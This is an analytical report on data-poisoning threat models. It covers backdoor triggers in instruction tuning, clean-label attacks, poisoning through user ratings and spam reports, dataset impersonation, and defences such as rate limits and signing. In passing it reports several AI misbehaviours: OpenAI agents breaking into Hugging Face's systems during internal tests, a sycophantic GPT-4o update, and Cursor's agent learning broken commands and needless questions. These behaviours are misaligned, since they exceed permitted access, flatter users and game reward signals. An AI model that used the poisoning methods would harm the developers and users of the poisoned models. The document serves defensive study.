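The Conversation's article compares data poisoning to civil disobedience and to sabotage in labour disputes. It cites AI's threats to jobs, democracy and the environment, and especially the use of creative work without permission, which critics in Britain call theft on an industrial scale. It argues that breaking rules can be justified when lawful practices cause serious injustice. It acknowledges that poisoners may face criminal penalties under US or UK computer-misuse laws and would probably breach AI companies' terms of service.

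TechRadar sympathizes with the artists but objects that adding false information worsens an existing problem and is unlikely to be a lasting solution. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, agrees that models are often easy to manipulate, but doubts that manipulating them counts as resistance to the exploitation of creative work or the flood of machine-generated text.

The objection about collateral damage applies much more to false stories than to Nightshade. An altered picture looks normal to people and affects only those who train on it, and a developer can avoid it by respecting the artist's wishes. The rabies story misled people who had asked a search engine a question, and it did very little harm to the companies that train models. The comparison with civil disobedience is also imperfect, because poison works best if nobody recognises it, while Rosa Parks, the article's example, openly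 refused to give up her seat.

The protesters' motives matter to a threat model mainly because they affect what the protesters will accept as success. An artist may be satisfied if the developer stops using their pictures, but someone who wants AI models to fail has no reason to stop when a filter removes the first batch of poisoned data.

### Scam addresses in generated code

Chen and colleagues' audit of scam addresses in generated code comes closest to showing a real effect of training. They excluded malicious content from search engines and other external tools, so the models could draw only on their training and the request. All four original models produced addresses on 2,029 of the same malicious domains, although three different companies had trained them. Chen and colleagues argue that the companies independently collected the same scam pages from the public web.

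The overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the models received the same requests. Of the 3,150 requests on which all four produced a malicious address, 1,991 (63%) already mentioned a scam address or domain, so the models may have agreed because they copied it. But copying can't explain all the overlap, because the newer models also produced malicious addresses on the 1,035 benchmark requests that mentioned no scam site, at rates from 13.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 48.8% for DeepSeek V3.1.

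Lucky guesses at a scammer's address are harder to rule out, but a tester could estimate how common they are by checking each domain's registration date. If a domain was registered only after the model's training data ended, the model must have guessed the address or copied it from the request. A high rate of such cases would weaken the argument that the model learned the addresses from its training data. If the tester ran the audit on a model with public training data, such as Olmo 3, they could search that data for the addresses directly.

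The link between training data and the theft that prompted the study is even less certain. Chen and colleagues list October 2023 as the end of GPT-4o's training data, and the victim lost his money in November 2024. To confirm the link, an investigator would have to establish which model the victim used, whether the scammers' documentation existed before that model's cut-off date, and whether ChatGPT searched the web during the conversation.

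Like the Pravda articles on obscure topics, the documentation also filled a gap, because the trading platform offered no official programming interface for the purchase the victim wanted to make. The scammers' pages used almost the same words as his request, so they would have been a close match for a search engine as well as for a model that had seen them in training.

Developers can protect users without knowing how a malicious address reached the model. Chen and colleagues recommend extracting every address from generated code and checking it against security services' lists of malicious sites before the user sees the program. Two general-purpose safety filters missed most of the 3,452 malicious programs. OpenAI's moderation service flagged none, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 8.4%. Giving GPT-4o web search and telling it to check its own addresses reduced the malicious share from 50%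 to 29%. Lists of known scams are also incomplete, and during the audit the researchers found 62 malicious domains that were not yet on a major blocklist.

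## Contributions to open datasets and material sent to their maintainers

An attacker who contributes to an open dataset sends examples directly to its maintainers, so this is an active route in Goldblum and colleagues' sense. The scammers in Chen and colleagues' study, by contrast, published their documentation without knowing whether anyone would train on it. A contributor can copy the dataset's format and often learns whether the maintainers accepted the examples, but the maintainers can inspect each example before adding it.

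### What happens to a submitted item

Suppose a small team maintains a public set of labelled bird photographs, and a birdwatcher emails them 50 new ones. Somebody has to open the message and copy the files, so they will probably look at the pictures. That person also decides on the species, but may take the sender's word for a bird they don't recognise. An email can also ask the team to correct existing labels. If the team agrees without checking, an outsider can relabel items as well as add them.

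Larger community datasets typically take contributions through a website or code repository. On a sharing service, people upload files and someone else labels them. An attacker can also publish a whole dataset and wait for developers to download it. The table shows typical arrangements, but a threat model should record each dataset's actual rules.

| What the attacker submits | Review | Who sets the label | How copies spread |
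|---|---|---|---|
| Files emailed to a maintainer | The maintainer looks at some or all of them | The maintainer, often following the sender's suggestion | In the dataset's next release |
| Examples for a community dataset | Anything from an automatic format check to a careful reading | The contributor | Larger collections copy the dataset |
| Samples uploaded to a sharing service | Mostly automatic analysis | The companies or programs that analyse the sample | Users of the service add samples to their own training data |
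| A whole dataset | None, unless the host or a downloader checks it | The publisher | Anyone can download, mix or republish it |

An open dataset can be copied into many other collections. Google fine-tuned its FLAN-PaLM model on more than a thousand open datasets, as Wan, Wallace and colleagues note in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023). A developer who assembles a collection of that size relies largely on whatever checks each maintainer made. If the bird team later finds a bad picture and deletes it, the picture remains in every collection that copied the earlier version until those maintainers delete it too.

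### Altered pictures with correct labels

Reviewers mostly check whether the label fits the item. A classifier converts each picture into a list of numbers, called features, and uses them to choose a label. Pictures that look quite different to a person can have similar features, which is why the feature-collision attacks that Goldblum and colleagues describe can pass the reviewers' check.

Suppose an attacker wants the finished model to label one particular photograph of a hawk as a sparrow. The attacker adjusts the pixels of ordinary sparrow photographs so that their features move towards those of the hawk photograph, while keeping each picture as close as possible to the original. The bird team sees sparrows labelled "sparrow" and accepts them. In training, the model learns to label pictures with such features as sparrows, so it gives the hawk photograph the same label.

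The attack targets one chosen photograph, and the attacker has to predict how the developer's network will represent it. This is easiest if the developer starts from a public pretrained network, leaves the part that computes features unchanged and trains only the final layer on new data. Most developers who reuse networks start from the same standard ones, so an attacker can design pictures that work against many developers. A developer who trains the whole network from scratch is harder to attack this way, although other clean-label attacks still work.

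Looking at the pictures more closely would not help the bird team much. A program that compares image features might detect a sparrow photograph whose features resemble a hawk's, but it would also flag unusual photographs of real sparrows, which are often the most useful additions to a dataset.

### One hundred examples in a community dataset

Wan and colleagues studied what a contributor could do to a language model through Super-NaturalInstructions, a large academic collection of tasks with instructions and example answers. Its compilers encourage anyone to submit tasks. The researchers assumed that an attacker could get 50 to 500 examples into the training data without seeing the model's weights. They added the poisoned examples to their own training data, so the study does not estimate how often the collection's reviewers would accept them.

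They fine-tuned versions of T5, an older Google language model, with 770 million to 11 billion parameters. The first attack used the name "James Bond" as a trigger, meant to make the model judge any text that mentioned it as positive. The training data consisted of about 500 examples from each of ten datasets on sentiment and offensive language. The researchers spread the poisoned examples over five of these datasets and tested the models on thirteen other tasks.

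With 100 wrongly labelled examples in its training data, the 3-billion-parameter model classified 92.8% of negative texts containing the name as positive. Its accuracy on ordinary inputs did not change. The researchers also tried other phrases, including "this talentless actor", which they trained the model to treat as a sign of praise.

They then repeated the attack with correctly labelled examples, choosing barely positive texts that another model had mistaken for negative. Because the labels are correct, the attack still works if the maintainer discards them and relabels the texts. This version was less effective. The model misclassified 55.6% of the test texts after 100 examples, 71.6% after 200 and 77.6% after 400.

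In a more ambitious attack, the researchers tried to make the model fail at every task, from translation to summarizing, when the input contained the trigger. They trained the model on 756 tasks and tested it on 119 others. With the most effective poison, the model's answers to inputs containing the trigger averaged two characters, compared with 27 for a clean model.

For this attack, the number of poisoned tasks mattered more than the number of poisoned examples. With 756 poisoned examples in two tasks, adding the trigger lowered the model's scores by 10.6 points, barely more than the 8.1 points for a clean model. With the same number of examples spread over 36 tasks, the scores fell by 43 to 46 points. A contributor who can submit to only one or two tasks therefore gains little from sending hundreds of examples.

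Poisoned examples made up a much larger share of the training data in these experiments than they would at a large developer. One hundred examples were about 2% of the training data in the James Bond experiment, but would be about 0.005% of the 2.1 million fine-tuning examples that *Alignment Pretraining* lists for the Olmo recipe. The later 250-document experiments suggest that a model isn't safe just because the poisoned share is small. However, they tested a different attack at a different stage of training, so they don't establish that 100 contributed examples would still work among two million.

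Wan and colleagues also warned that larger models are more vulnerable. In their James Bond attack, the 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many errors as the 770-million-parameter one. But in the attack on all tasks, the trigger lowered scores more for the smallest model (36.9 points) than for the largest (25.0 points). In the 250-document experiments, size made little difference. These results give developers no reason to rely on a model's size for protection, but they don't show that every attack gets easier as models grow.

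### Filtering the examples that the model gets wrong

The model has high error on the poisoned examples in these experiments, either because their labels are wrong or because the attacker chose examples with high error. Wan and colleagues used this property to find them. They trained the 3-billion-parameter model for two passes over the data, ranked all examples by the model's error, and removed the top 6.3%, which included half of the 100 wrongly labelled poisoned examples. After retraining, the attack worked on 35.2% of test texts instead of 92.8%, and accuracy on clean validation data fell by 3.0%.

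The removed 6.3% is roughly 315 examples, of which 50 were poison. A person could read that many in an afternoon, so a maintainer could use the ranking to choose which examples to review, then keep the good ones. The same share of 2.1 million examples would be more than 130,000, which is too many for a small team to read.

The filter's effectiveness also depends heavily on when in training it is applied. After six passes over the data, the model had learned much of the poison and no longer assigned it a low probability, so the researchers would have had to remove 53.2% of the data to catch half of the poison. With a model they had not fine-tuned, the figure was 22.4%. A developer who doesn't know whether the data is poisoned can't easily tell when to apply the filter.

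Another defence is to stop training early, because the model learned the ordinary task faster than the poison. After two passes through the data instead of ten, the attack succeeded 21.4% of the time, but validation accuracy was 4.5% lower. Training more slowly reduced the attack's success rate to 29.9% and lowered accuracy by 8.0%. The model loses accuracy whether or not anyone has attacked, so the loss is hard to justify for a dataset whose contributors are well known.

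### The VirusTotal samples

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue describes a possible real-world poisoning of a shared collection, VirusTotal, where people upload suspicious files and security companies obtain samples. In 2020, researchers at the antivirus company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Many samples had arrived within a short time. Their code was 74% to 98% similar and they all had the same compile time. The researchers found that someone had used a program to generate variants of one original file.

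According to MITRE, several security vendors started to classify the variants as this ransomware, although most of the variants would not run. The uploader did not have to control the labels because the vendors' tools assigned them predictably. The spam-filter attack by Nelson and colleagues similarly relies on recipients' labels.

McAfee's researchers examined the files, so the evidence for the uploads is reasonably good, but the evidence for poisoning is much weaker. MITRE states that the variants poisoned the data that machine-learning models use to recognise the ransomware, but it names no affected model and reports no change in any detector's accuracy. It lists the attacker as unknown, gives only the year and cites no references. The uploader may have wanted to damage detectors, or may only have been testing which variants detectors would miss.

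It is also debatable whether the labels were wrong. A file that can't run is harmless, but a vendor might reasonably want to flag one that consists mostly of ransomware code. A vendor could have measured the effect by training its detector with and without the variants and comparing the errors. The AI vulnerability database AVID (2023) also lists the case, but its entry is not independent confirmation, because it repeats the same account, credits McAfee and classes the case as an ATLAS case study. A threat model can cite VirusTotal as a case of suspicious mass submission, but not as an attack whose success was measured.

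### Datasets published under a trusted name

An attacker who publishes a whole dataset bypasses the maintainer and controls every example and label, but must persuade developers to use it. The attacker could choose an account name that resembles a known laboratory's, or offer a "cleaned" copy of a popular dataset in which most rows are identical to the original. A developer who checks a few hundred rows at random would probably miss a hundred bad ones among a million.

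In 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found a fake version of an OpenAI tool on Hugging Face, the largest public host of models and datasets. The fake installed software for stealing information from Windows computers. An attacker could imitate a trusted name in the same way to get people to download a poisoned dataset, though this malware did not poison anyone's training data.

Developers should therefore find a dataset through its maintainers' own website or paper rather than by searching the hosting site. If they use a modified copy, they can compare it with the original row by row and read only the rows that differ. Even a genuine dataset may contain files that nobody has checked. Goldblum and colleagues mention a report of possible malware in files from ImageNet, one of the most widely used image datasets.

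### When someone breaks into the host

Checks on contributors are of little use against an attacker who gains control of the site that stores the dataset, because this attacker can change files after reviewers have approved them. MITRE's definition of poisoning includes data that an attacker alters after gaining access to a system. A break-in at a host as large as Hugging Face could in principle affect many datasets at once.

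Such a break-in happened in July 2026. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its models had compromised Hugging Face's systems during internal cybersecurity tests. None of the published reports discussed here found that the models had altered a dataset.

Hugging Face published the first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July. The company reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, but "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications it hosts for users). Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) repeated this finding. Hugging Face made a stronger claim about its published software packages and container images, which it said it had "verified clean". Finding no evidence of tampering is weaker than verifying every file, particularly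 a few days after an intrusion.

Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, reproduces a later, more specific account. According to this account, the only customer content the intruders accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection with cybersecurity challenges and their solutions, and no other customer-facing models or datasets were affected. An intruder who wants solutions needs to read files and has no obvious reason to change them. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face later corrected its description of the datasets.

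The incident is evidence that an intruder can get into a major host's internal systems, but not that anyone has poisoned a dataset this way. A developer who downloaded a dataset before July 2026 can compare that copy with the current one without relying on the host's investigation. Matching files would show that nobody changed them in between. If the files differ, the dataset's change history should contain a legitimate edit by its maintainers that explains the difference.

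### Controls for contributors and versions

A maintainer should record who contributed each example and keep that record with the dataset when others copy it. If a contributor turns out to be malicious, everyone who has a copy can remove all of that person's examples. The record doesn't need to contain a legal name, and demanding one would put off many honest volunteers. But an account that takes a minute to create offers little protection, because an attacker can open dozens of them. Goldblum and colleagues describe attacks that use fake users against recommendation systems, and two attacks on systems that collect sensor readings from volunteers' phones and try to identify the truthful volunteers.

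Review by a second person mainly stops wrong labels. The reviewer should label the example before seeing the contributor's answer, and the maintainer should choose the reviewer, because an attacker with two accounts could otherwise approve their own work. In Wan and colleagues' James Bond experiment, an attacker limited to correct labels did worse with 400 examples than an attacker who could use wrong labels did with 100. Review therefore forces the attacker to submit more material, which makes it more useful to limit how much each contributor can submit.

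A limit can apply to the number of examples or the number of tasks. If an attack needs n examples spread over t tasks, and each account may submit at most m examples to at most s tasks, the attacker needs at least this many accounts:

$$k \ge \max\left(\frac{n}{m},\; \frac{t}{s}\right)$$

Suppose the attacker wants to place five examples in each of 36 tasks, or 180 in total. The attacker would need only two accounts under a limit of 100 examples per account, but twelve under a limit of three tasks per account. The task limit is better here because the attack on all tasks worked only when the poison was spread widely. It would not hinder an attack that needs only one task. It would also turn away some of the most productive contributors, so a maintainer could instead require a second reviewer for submissions beyond the limit.

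Differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one person's data can affect the model, gives a more formal version of the same idea. Goldblum and colleagues note that it provides some resistance to poisoning. In its strictest form, applied to each contributor's whole submission, it guarantees that

$$P(\text{backdoor} \mid \text{with poison}) \le e^{k\varepsilon} \, P(\text{backdoor} \mid \text{without poison})$$

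where k is the number of contributors the attacker controls and ε is a setting that is smaller when the protection is stronger. With ε = 0.5 and four false accounts, the poison can raise the probability of a backdoor by a factor of at most 7.4. With twenty accounts the factor is about 22,000, which is no protection at all. The guarantee is thus only as good as the maintainer's control over false accounts, and the noise that the method adds to training usually lowers accuracy.

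Signing each version of a dataset lets downloaders detect changes made after review. The maintainer calculates a hash of every file in a release and signs the list of hashes with a private key, which should not be stored on the hosting site. Someone who breaks into the host can replace both a file and the hash displayed beside it, but can't produce a valid signature without the key. Downloaders have to check the signature using the matching public key, which they must get from somewhere other than the host. Like a hash, the signature won't reveal poison that was already in the files when the maintainer approved them.

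A developer can also pin a dataset by recording the exact version and its hashes and refusing any other version until somebody has reviewed the changes. Pinning protects against later tampering and lets the developer repeat a training run. However, it also keeps any poison already in the pinned version, even after the maintainer has removed it from the current one. Developers therefore need to follow corrections to the datasets they pin, and maintainers can help by publishing a list of the examples they removed and why.

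## Inputs collected from deployed systems

If a developer retrains a product on what its users send, any user can add to the training set. Users send text, files, ratings or corrections, the system stores some of them, and the developer trains a new model on what was stored. A developer can pin an existing dataset to a reviewed version, but nobody can review inputs that users haven't sent yet. The developer then releases the new model to everyone, including people who never sent anything. An attacker can examine the result and try again in the next round of training.

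The attacker's power depends on which parts of a training example the product lets its users supply.

| Source of the example | Who writes the content | Who sets the label |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming email | The sender | The recipient or the filter |
| "Not spam" reports | Whoever sent the message, possibly the person reporting it | The user |
| Ratings of a chatbot's answers | The user writes the prompt, the model writes the answer | The user |
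| Suggestions in a code editor | The user writes the surrounding code, the model writes the suggestion | The user, by accepting or rejecting it |

### How a spam filter learns a word

The 2008 spam-filter study by Nelson and colleagues uses a filter simple enough to show exactly how an outsider's message changes a model. The filter, SpamBayes, is a free program that had more than 700,000 downloads at the time. In the study, an organisation runs it on everyone's incoming mail and retrains it periodically, for example weekly. The attacker can write anything in the body of an email but can't choose the headers, and the organisation always files the attacker's messages as spam.

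SpamBayes gives each word w a score between 0 (typical of legitimate mail) and 1 (typical of spam):

$$P_S(w) = \frac{N_S(w)/N_S}{N_S(w)/N_S \;+\; N_H(w)/N_H}$$

N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training set, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of each that contain the word. Suppose there are 1,000 of each kind, and a word appears in 5 spam messages (0.5%) and 50 legitimate ones (5%). Its score is 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.05), or about 0.09. The attacker then sends 100 messages containing the word, and they are added to the training set as spam. Now 105 of the 1,100 spam messages (about 9.5%) contain the word, so its score rises to 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.05), or about 0.66.

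A second step smooths the score, so that the filter doesn't draw strong conclusions from a word it has rarely seen:

$$f(w) = \frac{s}{s+N(w)}\,x + \frac{N(w)}{s+N(w)}\,P_S(w)$$

N(w) is the number of training messages that contain the word, x is the score the filter assumes for an unknown word, and s is the weight given to that assumption. With the illustrative values x = 0.5 and s = 1, the score of the word in the example goes from 0.10 to 0.66, so smoothing makes almost no difference.

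The scores of rare words move much further, because other people's legitimate mail protects a word only if it contains that word. Under the same settings, a word that appears in one legitimate message and no spam starts at 0.25. Ten attack messages raise it to 0.87, and a hundred raise it to 0.98. The same ten messages would move the more common word only to 0.23, because 50 legitimate messages contain it.

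SpamBayes classifies a new email by combining the scores of up to 150 of its words. It picks the words whose scores are furthest from 0.5 and ignores any that score between 0.4 and 0.6. By default, it labels a message legitimate if the combined score is 0.15 or less, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" otherwise. In the example, the attack makes a word that counted as evidence of legitimate mail count as evidence of spam.

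### The dictionary attack and the focused attack

In the dictionary attack, the attacker doesn't know what the victim's mail contains and so includes as many words as possible in each message. Nelson and colleagues tried a list of 98,568 English words and another of the 90,000 most common words on Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. The Usenet list did more damage because it contained slang and common misspellings. Adding 101 of these messages to a training set of 10,000 made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail.

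The often-quoted figure of 1% understates how much text the attacker sends, because each of these emails is very long. When the Usenet emails made up 2% of the messages, they contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail combined. A threat model for this route should therefore limit both the number and the length of the items a user can send.

The focused attack needs far fewer words but more knowledge of the target email. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who tries to stop a customer from receiving a competitor's bid by sending spam that contains the names of the competitor, its products and its employees. They simulated this on an inbox of 5,000 messages, with 20 legitimate emails as targets. When the attacker sent 300 messages and guessed 30% of the words in the target email, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets. When the attacker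 sent 100 messages and guessed half the words, the filter misclassified 32%.

### Testing a message's effect before accepting it

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact. Before the filter learns from a message, the defender trains one small filter with it and one without it, and compares their errors on other mail. The researchers used 20 training messages and 50 test messages, repeated the comparison with five random samples, and rejected any message that increased errors too much on average.

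Every dictionary-attack message lowered the number of correctly classified legitimate emails by at least 6.8 on average, and none of the 120 ordinary spam messages lowered it by more than 4.4. A cut-off between the two caught all the attack messages and rejected no ordinary spam. The researchers called these results preliminary. An attacker who knew the cut-off could presumably send shorter messages that each did slightly less harm.

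The defence failed against focused attacks. It detects harm only to the emails in its test set, while the contractor's messages harm one email that hasn't arrived yet. An organisation could add emails it wants to protect to the test set, such as old bids from regular suppliers, but it would have to guess the target.

Retraining to test each input also takes little compute only for models like SpamBayes, where training amounts to counting words. Nobody could retrain a large language model several times to test each rating. A developer could instead use a small model to test all the ratings from one account or one day together. This would take much less compute, but poison that affects the large model might have no visible effect on the small one.

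### False "not spam" reports in Gmail

Gmail users can report the spam filter's mistakes, so an attacker with Gmail accounts can control labels, unlike the attacker in the SpamBayes study. Bursztein, who led Google's research on preventing abuse, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts to do this between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

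This is stronger evidence that real attackers have tried this route than any of the propaganda cases is for the open web. The company that runs the filter saw the false reports itself, and such reports have little purpose except to change the filter. Bursztein does not say whether any of the attempts made the filter worse.

Users can also report legitimate material as abusive. Bursztein cites a group of 4chan users who left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in 2017. App ratings don't necessarily train a model, but the same people could mark a rival's newsletter as spam. Bursztein advises companies to check whether reports are authentic and combine them with other evidence before penalising anyone.

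A company can keep users from controlling labels by having software assign them. Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky, describes a spam model trained on the headers of received messages, with the verdicts of Kaspersky's existing anti-spam engine as labels. However, if a spammer finds a message that the engine misses, the new model learns from it as an example of legitimate mail.

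### What Tay learned

The best-known case is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, though it is much less clear than the Gmail reports. Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter and two other messaging services on 23 March 2016. In less than a day it was posting racist and sexist messages, and the company took it offline. CNNMoney (2016) reported that Tay would repeat anything a user said if told to "repeat after me", and that other users got it to agree with hateful statements. Microsoft called this a coordinated attack and admitted a "critical oversight".

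A program with a command to repeat text will repeat offensive text without any learning, and the developer can fix that by removing the command. Tay was poisoned only if users' messages changed how it later answered other people.

Some evidence suggests that the chatbot Tay learned from trolls' messages. An IEEE Spectrum article reproduced in the AI Incident Database states that Tay picked up the trolls' language and used it unprompted. In the article's example, a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay's answer mentioned Hitler. PromptRiskDB, which republishes case studies from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, gives a similar account and describes Tay's dataset as skewed by the attack. NIST seems to have had a similar case in mind, since it illustrates poisoning with a chatbot that picks up inappropriate language someone has slipped into its conversation records.

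Microsoft revealed very little. Ingram (2016), in Fortune, quotes a company statement that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". PCWorld reports that the head of Microsoft's research arm didn't explain how the attack worked, and that "many believe" Tay learned the phrases it repeated. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes Tay's website, which promised that chatting would make the experience "more personalized for you". This could mean that Tay remembered things about each user, which would not have affected anyone else.

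The Gervais answer doesn't show that the attack changed Tay for everyone, because Microsoft had also built Tay from public data, and nobody outside the company can tell which text the answer came from. Showing that would require Microsoft's own records, or Tay's answers to the same question from unconnected users before and after the attack. A threat model can cite Tay as a coordinated misuse of a chatbot that its maker described as learning from conversations, but not as a measured example of poisoning.

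### Changing a language model with ratings alone

Later chatbots ask users to rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and developers can train on these ratings. This looks safer than training on users' own words, because the model writes every answer. Earlier studies of poisoned preference data mostly assumed the attacker could write both prompts and answers, as some paid annotators can. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested an attacker who can only write prompts and rate answers.

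The attacker has to get the model to write a false statement before rewarding it. Hillel and colleagues did this with prompts that told the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one. The attacker then gives a thumbs-up if the model writes the false statement and a thumbs-down if it writes the true one. GPT-5 chose the false statement 43% of the time, so the prompting works on at least one large commercial model, but the researchers did not try to change GPT-5.

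The random choice is useful because ratings have little effect if the model almost never, or almost always, gives the answer that the attacker wants. Suppose the model has only two possible answers and gives the false one with probability p. The attacker gets a chance to reward it with probability p, and a reward can increase that probability only in proportion to the remaining 1 − p. The expected effect of one attempt is therefore:

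$$\text{effect} \propto p\,(1-p)$$

This is greatest at p = 0.5. If the model gave the false answer 1% of the time, the attacker would need about 25 times as many attempts for the same effect.

The researchers then trained Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 simulated ratings, of which 10% came from the attacker. They mostly used KTO, a training method that learns from responses rated individually as good or bad. One of the false claims was that an invented animal existed. The model chose this claim in 5% of two-option questions about the animal before training and 51% afterwards, or 65% if the attacker had added the question to the prompt. Its score on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed, so that test would not have revealed the attack.

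A second test used false financial news. The model chose the false option 34% of the time before the attack and 80.7% after it. With 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, it chose the false option 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ordinary feedback doesn't cancel the poison because most ordinary feedback is about other subjects. Similarly, a rare word in SpamBayes stays vulnerable however much honest mail the filter learns from, as long as none of that mail contains the word.

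All these figures come from questions that gave the model two answers to choose from. The attack did far worse on open questions, such as what the animal was. Even with 2,000 malicious ratings among 5,000, the model went back to what it had learned in pretraining. With 5,000 among 10,000, it gave poisoned answers 16% of the time. Ordinary users are much more likely to ask an open question than to offer a choice that includes the attacker's claim, so the study doesn't show that a few hundred ratings can make a chatbot spread false news.

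Insecure code was a more practical target than false claims. The researchers rewarded programs that didn't check whether a website was genuine, which leaves users open to interception. When 200 of the 2,000 ratings were malicious, the model left out this check in 60% of its answers to open programming requests. The researchers think this worked better because the model could already write such code and training only had to make it do so more often, whereas the false claims contradicted what it had learned.

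The training method also seems to matter. The researchers repeated the attack on claims about invented things with DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The effect was 11% on two-option questions, and the model gave poisoned answers to 5% of open ones. The researchers describe these effects as comparable to those of KTO, but the numbers don't support this. They tested no defences, such as a limit on ratings per account, and a real service might have noticed 200 ratings of nearly identical prompts.

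### A harmful change without an attacker

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, partly on the basis of ratings from its millions of users. It had to withdraw the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users and also supported their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

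OpenAI fine-tunes its models with reward signals, which score answers for qualities such as correctness and safety. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its earlier explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

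The ratings were probably honest. People tend to like answers that agree with them, and with enough users even a slight preference becomes a strong signal. An attacker with a few hundred accounts couldn't produce such a broad shift, so the episode isn't evidence that a small group can change ChatGPT. The effect of the ratings also can't be separated from the effects of the update's other changes, which included fresher data and the use of users' saved memories.

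The failure of OpenAI's checks is more relevant to a threat model. The new model did well on the company's standard tests, but none of the tests run before release measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that had helped make the model sycophantic. A group of malicious users could likewise use their ratings to affect both the training and the trial.

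OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. It changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours and was possible only because the company still had the older model and could switch everyone back to it.

### Products that train on their users

Programming tools are some of the clearest current examples of this loop. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced that from 24 April 2026 the company would train models on data from its programming assistant, Copilot. The data include what users type, what the assistant produces, code snippets and the surrounding context. The change applies to users on the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless they opt out, and excludes Business and Enterprise customers.

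The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models* adds that the data include file names, repository structure and user feedback. GitHub may share the data with its owner, Microsoft, but not with outside model providers, and people who had already opted out stay opted out. heise online's *Only with opt-out* reports that students and teachers with free Pro accounts are exempt.

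Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, updates its models much more often than OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which had five major updates in roughly its first year in ChatGPT. Cursor trains Tab, the model that suggests a programmer's next edit, on which suggestions people accept and reject, and releases new versions throughout the day. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor also trains Composer, its programming agent, on users' behaviour and can produce a new version every five hours, according to a description that Daily Dose of DS dates to March 2026.

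Such signals can go wrong even without an attack. daily.dev's summary of Cursor's post reports that Composer's edits lasted longer and fewer users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages. But during training, the model also learned to issue broken tool commands, because these did not receive the negative score that a bad edit would have. It also sometimes put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. An attacker might find similar loopholes deliberately.

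Opt-outs protect the privacy of people who use them, but they don't exclude attackers, who can choose not to opt out. They can also increase an attacker's share of the data. An attacker who supplies 100 items alongside 10,000 honest ones has about 1% of the total, and this rises to about 2% if half the honest users opt out. GitHub's exclusion of business customers has a similar disadvantage, because it removes data from accounts with contracts and administrators but leaves data from free accounts, which are probably the easiest for an attacker to create.

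The size of these products offers some protection against an untargeted attack, since even one per cent of Tab's requests would be 4 million a day. But an attacker who wants to influence suggestions for one little-used library competes only with feedback from the few programmers who use it.

### Limiting what users can change

Bursztein recommends that no small group of accounts or internet addresses should be able to supply a large part of the training data. A developer can cap the number of examples from each account, or give each further example less weight. If every example counts for a fraction d of the previous one, the total weight of m examples from one account is:

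$$\sum_{k=1}^{m} d^{\,k-1} = \frac{1-d^m}{1-d} < \frac{1}{1-d}$$

With d = 0.9, an account can't count for more than ten full examples, however many it sends. An attacker who wanted the weight of the 100 ratings in the false-news experiment would need at least eleven accounts. That isn't many, and Bursztein notes that sellers on underground forums trade accounts and internet addresses because so many services impose limits. For a free product, the developer should therefore set the cap according to the price of an account. A separate cap for each subject would help with rare subjects, where a few accounts may provide most of the feedback.

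Weighting feedback by an account's history makes newly created accounts less useful to an attacker. A developer might give full weight only to accounts that have existed for several months and whose past ratings mostly agreed with those of trusted reviewers. The attacker then has to prepare accounts in advance or steal established ones. An attacker can easily fake agreement by correctly reporting obvious spam for weeks before starting to lie. The rule also reduces the influence of honest newcomers, who may be the first to notice a new problem.

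Holding data back for a few days before training gives the developer time to notice a campaign and remove it, and makes it harder for attackers to see which attempts worked. A spam filter can't delay everything, because it has to adapt to new kinds of spam, but it could immediately accept reports that agree with its current verdict and hold only those that contradict it. It would then hold false "not spam" reports like those Gmail received. A product that retrains every five hours has little time for review unless it trains on older data.

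Before releasing a retrained model, a developer can compare it with the previous one. Bursztein suggests running both on the same traffic without showing users the new model's output, or trying the new model on a small share of users. He also recommends a fixed set of attacks and normal content that every new model must classify correctly. People outside the feedback loop have to write and label this set, because if the developer takes it from recent user reports, an attacker can influence the test as well as the training.

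Comparing each new model only with the previous version misses gradual attacks, which Barreno and colleagues warned about in 2006. Suppose a developer releases a new version every five hours, or about 34 a week, and investigates only when the error rate rises by more than 0.1 percentage points between versions. The error rate could then rise by more than 3 points in a week without an alarm. The developer should also compare each new model with one from several months earlier, and keep that older version ready to restore.

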